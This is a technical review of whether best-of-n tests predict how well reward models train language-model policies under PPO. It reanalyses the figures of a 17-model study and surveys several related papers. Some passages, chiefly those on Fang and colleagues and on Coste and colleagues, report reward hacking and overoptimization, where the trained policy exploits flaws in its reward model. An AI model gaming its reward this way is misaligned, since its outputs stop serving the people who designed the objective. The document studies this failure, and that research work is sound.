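All 17 reward models had to use the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is complicated to implement otherwise. This ruled out reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B, including one that scored 73.3 on the benchmark, higher than any of the 17.

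A reward model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints it descends from. Twelve of the 17 reward models were "matched" (the paper calls them "on-policy"), meaning that they came from a Tulu checkpoint, like the policy, and that their training data included the Tulu preference mix, which also supplied the PPO prompts. For three of these, models 10 to 12, Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped preference labels to produce bad reward models.

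The other five were mismatched in one of two ways. Models 13 to 15 started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same pretrained base as Tulu but got its later training from Meta. Models 16 and 17 started from Tulu 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork mix, a set of 80,000 preference pairs drawn from existing datasets.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
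|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu + Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu + Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu + Skywork | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
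| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
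| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Policies trained with reward models 2 and 8 beat the DPO model, and the policy trained with model 7 equaled it. Training with model 12 made the policy 16 points worse. Model 12's benchmark score of 6.1% is far below chance, so it had learned something close to the reverse of the intended preferences, and both best-of-n and reinforcement learning favored bad answers as a result.

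### How well best-of-16 predicted PPO

Malik and colleagues compare each set of results with the benchmark, but they do not report the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO. The figures in this part are a new calculation from the 17 pairs in the table. If b is a reward model's best-of-16 score, p is its PPO score, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

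Best-of-16 and PPO scores correlate strongly across all 17 reward models (r = 0.85), but almost entirely because of model 12. Without it, r falls to 0.18. Model 12 scored 29 points below average in best-of-16 and 19 points below average in PPO, so it contributes 552 of the roughly 610 in the numerator of r.

The next table repeats the calculation for several groups. It also counts the pairs in each group where the reward model with the higher best-of-16 score trained the better policy. This count is closer to the decision a developer makes, and one extreme model can't dominate it. It leaves out the one pair with equal PPO scores, models 10 and 15.

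| Reward models included | Number | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.85 | 74 of 135 (55%) |
| All except model 12 | 16 | 0.18 | 58 of 119 (49%) |
| All except the flipped-label models (10–12) | 14 | −0.54 | 34 of 91 (37%) |
| Matched models with normal labels (1–9) | 9 | −0.11 | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| All from Tulu checkpoints (1–12, 16, 17) | 14 | 0.97 | 68 of 91 (75%) |
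| Tulu checkpoints, normal labels (1–9, 16, 17) | 11 | 0.40 | 34 of 55 (62%) |

Despite the correlation of 0.85, best-of-16 ranked only 55% of the pairs correctly, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The rank correlation over all 17 reward models, which uses only the order of the scores, is about 0.14.

No developer would knowingly consider a reward model trained on flipped labels, so the results without models 10 to 12 are more relevant to an actual choice. In those results the correlation is negative, and choosing the reward model with the *lower* best-of-16 score would have been right 63% of the time. The negative correlation comes mainly from models 13 to 15, and a different mix of matched and mismatched models would give a different number, so this result doesn't show that low best-of-16 scores are a good sign in general.

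The samples are also small. With the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to just below zero for the correlation of −0.54, and from −0.27 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.40 among the Tulu-based models. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation assumes the reward models are independent, but many of the 17 share a starting checkpoint and most of their training data.

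The correlation depends heavily on lineage. Among the 14 reward models from Tulu checkpoints, it is 0.97. It falls to about 0.80 without model 12, and to 0.40 without all three flipped-label models. Best-of-16 was therefore good at separating broken reward models from working ones of the same lineage, but much worse at ranking the working ones.

### Why the nine good matched models were so hard to rank

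The PPO scores of models 1 to 9 are all between 59.5 and 60.7. Their best-of-16 scores vary much more, from 48.0 to 53.8, and their benchmark scores range from about 50 to 69. Malik and colleagues say that PPO performance saturates quickly, so that once a matched reward model is reasonably good, further improvement on the benchmark brings no visible gain in the trained policy. They note that earlier work on PPO found much the same.

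Model 9 shows the clearest mismatch between best-of-16 and reinforcement learning results. It has the lowest benchmark score of the nine and by far the lowest best-of-16 score, yet its policy scored 60.2, higher than five of the other eight. Model 10, one of those with flipped labels, scored almost two points higher than Model 9 in best-of-16, but its policy scored nearly four points lower. Model 8 produced the best policy of all but ranked tenth of the 17 in best-of-16.

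Differences this small may be mostly noise. Models 4 and 7 have the same starting checkpoint, preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but their PPO scores differ by 0.8 points, two-thirds of the range across all nine. Models 13 and 14 also share a recipe and differ by 1.3 points. Two pairs give only a rough idea of the noise, but they suggest that repeating a recipe could produce differences as large as those among all nine. If so, no test could reliably predict the nine models' order, and the correlation of −0.11 is weak evidence about best-of-n.

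It is less clear why the scores level off near 60. The preference data may set the limit, since DPO reached 60.3 from the Tulu pairs without any reward model. Models 1 to 3 also had the Skywork pairs, for a total of about 350,000 instead of 270,000, but did no better. Under the scaling law that Aouad and colleagues proposed in 2026, that much extra data would raise the ceiling by only about 1%, which roughly fits this result. The limit could also come from the training settings or the nine tasks, and these runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

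The best-of-16 score's failure to predict training results would have hardly hurt a developer choosing among these nine reward models. The policies trained with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reward models reached 60.4 and 60.2, respectively. But a developer who kept improving the best-of-16 score, expecting the trained policy to improve too, would waste some effort.

### The three reward models with the highest best-of-16 scores

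The choice matters much more when the candidates include models 13 to 15. These models had the three highest best-of-16 scores (56.4, 55.7 and 54.7), but their order reversed under PPO, where they scored 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4.

The order within the three doesn't mean much, because models 13 and 14 share a recipe and differ by about as much as chance might explain. The gap between the three and the matched models is harder to attribute to chance. On average, the three scored 3.7 points higher than models 1 to 9 in best-of-16 and 4.5 points lower in PPO.

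A developer choosing the reward model with the highest best-of-16 score would have picked model 13. PPO would then have improved the policy by 0.4 points, whereas model 8 could have improved it by 6.6. If the developer had considered only Tulu-based reward models, they would have picked model 2, whose policy came within 0.3 points of the best result. Most of the gain over model 13 comes from excluding the Llama-based models, because a random choice among the 11 Tulu-based models with normal labels would have reached 59.6 on average.

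Models 13 to 15 were better than the others at picking good answers from the policy's own output, but worse at training it. An unsuitable source of answers can't explain this reversal, because PPO trained the same policy that wrote the best-of-16 answers. A badly chosen penalty is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a penalty coefficient of 0.0325. They attribute the gap to the mismatch between reward model and policy.

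Only the three mismatched reward models based on Llama were strong in best-of-16, although the paper describes all five that way. The other two, models 16 and 17, scored 50.0 and 49.2, lower than eight of the nine good matched models, and their PPO scores of 57.0 and 58.5 were also lower. Best-of-16 therefore revealed the weakness of training only on Skywork data, while the benchmark did not, since both models scored above 65 on it. But best-of-16 completely missed the problem with starting from a Llama checkpoint.

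### What the two scores measure

The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different tasks. For PPO, Malik and colleagues used nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. They left out HumanEval because it overlaps with HumanEval+, and DROP, a reading test, because of problems extracting answers. The suite has twelve entries, so they must have left out one more. If it was the safety average, the remaining nine scores published in *Tulu 3* average 54.0 for the SFT model and 60.3 for the DPO model, almost exactly the reported figures. The nine tasks would then be the seven from best-of-16 plus MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

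The extra tasks could affect the comparison. The DPO model scored 9.3 points higher than the SFT model on TruthfulQA, about a sixth of its total gain on those nine tasks. More than a third of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 12.4 to 33.5. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 81.4 to 78.6. If PPO changes the policy in a similar way, the PPO model's average depends heavily on a few tasks, one of which has no counterpart in the best-of-16 test.

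Only scores within the same column can safely be compared. Model 13 scores 56.4 with best-of-16 and 54.5 with PPO, but that doesn't show that best-of-16 works better, because the columns cover different tasks and count successes differently. The Tulu 3 suite counts a HumanEval+ problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes, whereas best-of-16 keeps a single answer.

A more serious problem is that reporting the best checkpoint can hide overoptimization. If one policy peaks at 60 and stays there, while another peaks at 60 and then falls to 50, both count as 60. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps and uses the final policy would see a large difference between the two reward models. Selecting the best checkpoint may partly explain why the nine good matched models look so similar.

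Picking the best checkpoint also tends to inflate the score, because random error helps decide which checkpoint scores highest. Suppose a run has ten equally good checkpoints whose measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. This error grows with the number of checkpoints and settings the experimenter tries, and 0.6 points is large when nine reward models lie within 1.2 points of each other.

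All the PPO results also come from one 8-billion-parameter starting policy, and even the mismatched reward models derive from the same pretrained Llama base as that policy. The experiment shows that best-of-n and PPO can disagree sharply in an ordinary setup, but not how often this happens with other policies, larger models or other reinforcement learning algorithms.

### The same pattern on other benchmarks

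Like RewardBench 2, other benchmarks gave high scores to the reward models that trained weak policies. Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 models on the first RewardBench, on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and style, and on the two parts of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, one for correctness and one for human preference. Models 13 to 15 had the top three scores on all of these except the human-preference part, where they were among the highest.

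The same calculation as before, without the flipped-label models, gives a negative correlation with PPO for every test.

| Test | Correlation with PPO, 14 reward models |
|---|---|
| RewardBench (first version) | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | −0.72 |
| Frick and colleagues, correctness | −0.72 |
| Best-of-16 | −0.54 |
| Frick and colleagues, human preference | −0.29 |

Best-of-16 predicts reinforcement learning outcomes somewhat better than most of the benchmarks do, partly because it gives models 16 and 17 lower scores. Over all 17 reward models, its correlation with those outcomes is 0.85, compared with 0.72 for RewardBench 2. Running best-of-n on the policy's own answers therefore adds some information to a benchmark score, but in this experiment it adds far too little to make up for the effect of lineage.

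Later work has found similarly weak links between benchmark accuracy and training results. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a judgment on two answers instead of giving each a number. It trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of several such models and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. The correlation between this average and the reward model's accuracy was 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on the human-preference data from Frick and colleagues. A stricter measure, which counts a verdict only if the written reasoning also agrees with a reference explanation, correlated above 0.9 with the training results. This is promising, but it rests on a handful of reward models, some of which had been trained to score well on that kind of measure.

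A narrow range of accuracies may again partly explain the weak correlation in *R-Align*. On HelpSteer3, another of its three benchmarks, all the reward models had accuracies between about 73% and 76%, which left little difference to predict from. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for the first RewardBench, where good reward models typically score above 90. It reports that a higher score did not necessarily lead to a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, and suggests that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more at that level. Neither comparison involves best-of-n.

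### Take the recipe

Malik and colleagues conclude that high benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results. For best-of-n, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide for choosing an existing reward model. For PPO, they advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading its checkpoint. This means training a new reward model from the developer's own policy lineage, using the high-scoring model's preference data and settings.

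Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, makes the same distinction in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. He advises organizations that do their own reinforcement learning to adopt the practices and datasets behind leading reward models. He says those that only want to select answers or filter data can choose the best-scoring reward model for their domain.

Models 2 and 13 provide one example of what this advice can achieve. They have the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, but model 2 starts from Tulu 8B SFT. The policy trained with model 2 scored 60.4, compared with 54.5 for model 13. Model 2's best-of-16 score was 2.6 points lower than model 13's, so a developer comparing the two by best-of-n alone would have rejected model 2.

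## What have other studies found with the same reward model in both?

A few other studies have used the same reward models for both best-of-n and PPO. In each of them, the clear winner in best-of-n also did well in training, which is more encouraging than what Malik and colleagues found. But best-of-n results poorly predicted how much better the trained policy would be, and they didn't predict that some reward models would fail during training.

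Reinforcement learning outcomes were also easier to predict from best-of-n results in these studies, because all the reward models in each study came from the same model family as the policy. None had the kind of mismatch that made the prediction unreliable for the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2.

### A large gap in best-of-n became a small one in training

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained four reward models, one at each of two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) on each of two sets of preference data. One set was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 synthetic preference pairs. The other, Mix, combined UltraFeedback with five more datasets. The policy was Tulu 2 13B SFT, from the generation before Tulu 3, and the reward models also started from Tulu 2.

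In the best-of-16 test, every reward model chose from the same stored answers. The researchers used only evaluations that call for a long written answer, because on a multiple-choice test the reward model would just pick the right option. For PPO, they trained on UltraFeedback prompts and averaged the results over 11 evaluations. They then repeated the PPO runs on a mixed set of prompts with more math and programming.

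| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, Mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, Mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Without a reward model, the starting policy scored about 51 on the best-of-16 evaluations and 56.8 on the full set, so the best-of-16 and PPO columns are on different scales.

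The 70B UltraFeedback reward model came first in best-of-16 and trained the best policy with PPO. The 13B Mix model came first on RewardBench but trained the worst policy. Best-of-16 ranked four of the six pairs of reward models in the same order as PPO, while RewardBench did so for only one. Both pairs that best-of-16 ordered differently included the 13B UltraFeedback model, which came last in best-of-16 but second under PPO.

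Scores varied less across reward models under PPO, spanning 1.2 points compared with 4.2 in best-of-16. Replacing the 13B UltraFeedback model with the 70B one raised the best-of-16 score by 4.2 points but the PPO score by only 0.6. Most of the PPO gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy there rose from 53% to 58%, which added about 0.4 points to the overall average because GSM8K counts for one-twelfth of it.

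A spread of 1.2 points could easily be noise, since Malik and colleagues saw differences of about that size between policies trained with the same recipe. But the four reward models ranked in the same order when Ivison and colleagues changed the prompts. A random ordering would have only a 1 in 24 chance of matching the first, so the order probably reflects a real difference between these four reward models. It is weaker evidence about the two datasets, because a second reward model trained on the same data might have turned out differently.

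One reason for the smaller gap may be that best-of-16 tested each reward model on the evaluation prompts. PPO trained on other prompts, so what the policy learned had to transfer. When PPO trained on GSM8K's own training prompts instead, both 70B reward models produced large gains on GSM8K, and the best policy reached 62%, up from 46% before training. The policy trained with the 70B Mix reward model on UltraFeedback prompts had reached only 51.5%, so that run made little use of the reward model's ability to grade math answers well.

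The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of reward model. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy based on Llama 3 started at 61.3. PPO with a 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised its score to 65.8 when trained on UltraFeedback prompts but lowered it to 58.9 when trained on the mixed prompts. The reward model would have had a single best-of-n score, which could not have predicted the 6.9-point difference between the two resulting policies.

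### Does a better reward model stop helping?

Ivison and colleagues found only small gains from much larger reward models, and Malik and colleagues found that PPO scores leveled off once a matched reward model was reasonably good. If PPO generally gained little from improving an already good reward model, it would rarely matter that best-of-n has trouble ranking good reward models.

*Nemotron-Cascade* has no best-of-n results, but it compared reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones kept improving the trained policy on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat. The leveling off may therefore depend on the tasks or on the range of reward models.

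An overall average can also hide large differences on a single task. The policy that Ivison and colleagues trained with the 70B Mix model ranked third overall, but it won 31.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while the other three policies won between 25.7% and 26.7%. A developer building a chat assistant might reasonably have preferred that policy to the one that ranked first overall.

The best point to stop training also varied between tasks. As PPO continued, AlpacaEval scores kept rising, while scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Which of two trained policies ranks higher can therefore depend on the evaluation and on when training stops.

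### Similar in best-of-n, different under PPO

All four of those reward models improved the policy. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026), Fang, Han and colleagues found reward models that looked about equally good in best-of-n but behaved very differently in training.

Fang and colleagues studied disagreement between annotators. If three out of four people prefer answer A, a reward model can learn from that 75% share (a soft label) or treat A as the winner (a hard label). They trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on each kind of label. A third baseline, the Gaussian model, predicted an average score for each answer and how uncertain that score was. They compared these baselines with three versions of their own method, which adds rough labels for whether an answer meets a low and a high quality threshold.

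All six reward models started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and were trained on about 8,000 comparisons. The policy was the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. Fang and colleagues ran best-of-n with n up to 64, and PPO on 20,000 prompts with a penalty coefficient of 0.02. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, provided the gold reward for both methods on the same 500 held-out prompts.

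The three versions of the new method beat the three baselines in best-of-n and performed well throughout PPO, so best-of-n correctly predicted the largest difference. The baselines performed similarly to one another in best-of-n, but under PPO the gold reward fell quickly with the hard-label and Gaussian models and did not fall as quickly with the soft-label model. Fang and colleagues attribute the rapid decline to reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited flaws in the reward model.

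A developer choosing among the baselines would have had little reason to prefer the soft-label model. Best-of-n results showed no clear difference, and RewardBench accuracy was misleadingly lowest for the soft-label model, at 71.7%, compared with 73.2% for the Gaussian model and 75.9% for the hard-label model.

The experiment used a very small policy, and its gold reward came from another reward model. Fang and colleagues also sampled more varied answers for best-of-n (temperature 1.0) than for PPO (0.7), so the two tests differed in more than the optimizer. The result is still a clear example of best-of-n missing a difference that appeared in training, and lineage can't explain it because all six reward models started from the same checkpoint.

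### Would a much larger n have revealed the problem?

Best-of-64 moves only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, while a PPO run can move much further. One remedy would be to raise n until best-of-n also reaches the answers where the reward model fails.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from the open Pythia family and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

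They wanted to know whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. For each ensemble they trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in one of three ways:

- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five scores.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the five scores.

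Suppose the five reward models score an answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0. The one very high score raises the mean to 2.6. The worst-case score is 1.9, and the uncertainty-weighted score is about 1.88 with a penalty weight of 0.5, which worked best in the best-of-n tests. The outlier has little effect on either of these conservative scores.

In best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The conservative methods showed no overoptimization even at n = 12,500, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

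The conservative methods also matched or beat single reward models under PPO, at every penalty coefficient that Coste and colleagues tried, so the ranking from best-of-n carried over. Best-of-n had not overoptimized against the conservative ensembles, but PPO without a KL penalty did, though less than against a single reward model. A small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented this with almost no loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

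A developer could therefore have used best-of-n to choose the ensemble method, but not to decide whether the training run needed a KL penalty. Even with 12,500 samples per prompt, best-of-n did not reproduce what happened in training. Its KL reached only 8.4 nats. Most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats but still went far beyond 8.4, even allowing for the different way Coste and colleagues estimated KL for PPO.

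They also measured how much the five reward models disagreed as training went on. When PPO optimized the mean score without label noise, the variance of the scores almost tripled, evidently because the policy was moving toward answers that the models scored less consistently. With label noise, the variance grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% with an uncertainty penalty.

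Fang and colleagues found a similar benefit from caution in best-of-n. Their reward models predict an average and a standard deviation for each answer's score, so the researchers could select answers by a low percentile of the predicted distribution instead of its average. At the tenth percentile, an answer with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would count as 1.36. Selecting by lower percentiles led to better gold scores.

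Raising n this far also removes much of best-of-n's savings in compute. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues about 700 GPU-hours, close to the 768 that Malik and colleagues needed for one PPO run with a larger policy. Researchers can reuse the stored answers with many reward models, but the first comparison still requires generating them all.

The speed of learning with PPO also varied between reward models. With the largest ones (1.3 billion parameters), the policy improved so slowly that Coste and colleagues doubled training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. Best-of-n selects an answer in one step, so it cannot show how long a policy would take to learn from a reward model.

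Their results for single reward models are averages over the five members of an ensemble, so the experiment tests whether best-of-n can rank ways of combining reward models, but not whether it can rank the five individual models.

### How well did a small best-of-n test predict PPO?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* comes closest to measuring how well best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning outcomes. The policy and all ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the reward models differed in how many of their training labels had been flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations.

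For each combination, the researchers optimized the policy against the proxy and, separately, against the gold reward model with the same settings. They measured success as

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{start}})}{J(\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{start}})}$$

where J is a policy's average gold reward. If optimizing the gold reward directly would gain 2 points and optimizing the proxy gains 1.5, the result is 0.75. They did this with best-of-1,280 and with PPO without a KL penalty, on 2,733 prompts.

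They also tried several cheap tests on just five answers per prompt. One was a best-of-5 score, the gold reward of the proxy's favorite answer as a share of the largest possible improvement over the average answer. The rank correlations between the cheap tests and the full results were:

| Cheap test | With best-of-1,280 results | With PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair of answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
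| Accuracy on all pairs of five answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Best-of-5 predicted PPO results moderately well, but no better than simple accuracy on the same five answers did. It also predicted best-of-1,280 results no better than it predicted PPO results. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from using mild optimization to predict strong optimization, and not only from the difference between sampling and training.

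The paper doesn't report the correlation between the best-of-1,280 and PPO results. Accuracy on the original RewardBench answers had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-1,280 results and 0.61 with the PPO results, but those figures fit almost any relationship between the two sets of results.

The experiments on what kind of accuracy mattered for each method are more informative. The researchers sorted answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Best-of-n results depended most on how well the reward model separated middling answers from poor ones, while PPO results depended more on how well it separated the best answers from middling ones. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which leads the policy to write mostly highly ranked answers that the reward model must then distinguish between.

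A reward model's accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with its best-of-n results on math, but at only 0.15 with its PPO results on math. The researchers suggest that different types of prompts influence each other during PPO, which cannot happen in best-of-n.

A stronger KL penalty might be expected to make PPO more predictable by keeping the policy closer to its start. The researchers tested this with accuracy as the predictor:

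| Penalty coefficient | Rank correlation with PPO results | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Mean reciprocal rank measures how highly the policy trained with the most accurate reward model ranked. It would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. A moderate penalty seemed to make the overall order of the policies easier to predict but the best policy harder to predict. A developer who will train only one policy cares mainly about predicting the best one.

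Some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.67 may be noise. The main experiment also used a coefficient of zero and, according to the paper, the same reward models, but its rank correlation was 0.61 instead of 0.48. That unexplained difference of 0.13 makes it hard to conclude much from the rise.

The correlations probably also overstate how well the tests that take little compute predict RL outcomes. Flipping different shares of the labels produces reward models of widely varying quality within one lineage, and best-of-16 did well under those conditions in RewardBench 2.

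### Papers that report both but leave the forecast untested

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports best-of-n and PPO results for the same method, but not for the same reward models. The best-of-n test used reward models built on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, while the PPO test used one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on different data. The paper can therefore show, at most, whether the method's advantage carries over from best-of-n to PPO.

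The new method did best in the best-of-n test, but its PPO gains are uncertain. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over two starting policies, but the averages it gives for those policies don't match the eight benchmark scores it lists for each. With averages recalculated from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, accounts for 4.9 of the 7.5 points. By the same calculation, four of the five competing methods improved the second policy more than the new method did.

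*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models follow individual preferences, compares its ranking of reward models with their rankings under best-of-n and PPO. The rank correlations are weak, at 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Two other benchmarks in the same comparison have weaker correlations, at 0.09 with best-of-n, and 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO.

The paper doesn't correlate best-of-n with PPO directly, but the similar figures are a hint that the two rankings resembled each other. All the rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for six reward models. They are consistent with best-of-n and PPO rankings that differ only in the order of two adjacent reward models. Other pairs of rankings could produce the same figures, so this is weak evidence for the forecast.

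Frick and colleagues also trained policies with several reward models, but they used DPO, so their results don't test a forecast of reinforcement learning.

### Very little evidence on GRPO

The studies above that ran both best-of-n and reinforcement learning all used PPO. GRPO results might match best-of-n results more often, because GRPO usually cancels out the overall scale of the scores. But its policy also changes during training, so it could still produce answers that a best-of-n test never samples. Published comparisons of best-of-n and GRPO across several reward models are hard to find, so it is unclear which effect matters more.

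*EnGRICH* (October 2026) used GRPO to train the same starting policy separately with four generative reward models. Each run lasted 100 steps and used the same prompts and tournament scoring procedure, so only the reward model changed. Running best-of-n with the same four reward models on the starting policy's answers would show whether it ranks each of the six pairs in the same order as GRPO.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) used GRPO to compare its own scoring method, FLIP, with the common approach of asking a language model to judge the answers. It trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,000 real user prompts, with eight answers to each. Two scoring methods give only one pair to rank, and a random guess would rank it correctly half the time.

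Papers that introduce reward model benchmarks often check them against best-of-n results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared its ranking of 20 reward models with their best-of-16 results. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling conversations, describes predicting "downstream alignment performance" as a core requirement and tests this with best-of-n on four policies. It grades the selected answers with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity that the paper calls a surface-level metric. These checks are useful for choosing a reward model to select answers, but they don't show how well the same reward models would train a policy. Malik and colleagues say best-of-n is better seen as a way of using more compute when generating answers.

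### The studies side by side

The reward models from Tulu checkpoints are the part of RewardBench 2 that can be fairly compared with the other studies. Among these models, best-of-16 ranked 75% of pairs correctly, or 62% when the flipped-label models are excluded. In the experiment by Ivison and colleagues, best-of-n ranked four of six pairs correctly, which is within that range, although six pairs are too few to estimate a rate.

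| Study | Policy | Algorithm | Reward models | Did the best-of-n order hold in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B, GPT-3 family | PPO | A range of sizes, 3M to 3B | Roughly, across model size and amount of data |
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4B, Pythia | PPO | Ensembles of 5, compared with single models | Yes for conservative ensembles over single models, but overoptimization returned without a KL penalty |
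| Ivison and colleagues | 13B, Tulu 2 | PPO | 4 | The winner held, and 4 of 6 pairs |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 8B, Llama 3 | PPO | 10 | Partly, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between best-of-5 and PPO |
| Malik and colleagues | 8B, Tulu 3 | PPO | 17 | Barely, with 74 of 135 pairs |
| Fang and colleagues | 1B, Llama 3.2 | PPO | 6 | The new method stayed ahead, but baselines that were similar in best-of-n diverged |

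## Why can a reward model that ranks answers well still train a model poorly?

Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, two reward models that rank every answer identically will give identical best-of-n results. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores, so one may train a policy much faster than the other, or toward different answers.

The gaps between reward scores affect training from the first update, while the policy is still writing its original answers, so raising n does not help. This problem is separate from policy drift, in which training leads to answers that a best-of-n test never samples.

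### Three reward models with the same ranking

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. It writes the worst one 50% of the time, the middle one 30% and the best one 20%. Reward models A, B and C all rank the answers correctly but score them differently.

Best-of-4 returns the best answer whenever it is among the four samples, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Replacing every score r with f(r), where f is any strictly increasing function, leaves best-of-n unchanged because the answer with the highest r also has the highest f(r). The function can even be different for each prompt.

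The tilted policy, which maximizes the KL-penalized objective, does depend on the gaps. With a penalty coefficient β of 1, the three reward models produce quite different policies.

| Reward model | Scores (worst, middle, best) | Best-of-4: best answer | Tilted policy: middle answer | Tilted policy: best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 59% | 29% | 53% |
| B | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 59% | 31% | 23% |
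| C | 0, 1.9, 2 | 59% | 50% | 37% |

Under B, the best answer's probability barely rises above its starting value of 20%. Lowering the coefficient β to 0.1 would give B the same result as A, so a developer could correct for scores that are uniformly too close together. But a training run normally uses one coefficient for all prompts. If a reward model's score gaps are wide on math questions and narrow on legal ones, no single coefficient suits both.

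C has a different problem, which no choice of β removes entirely. Its scores are as spread out as A's, but it scores the middle answer almost as high as the best one, so the middle answer becomes the most common.

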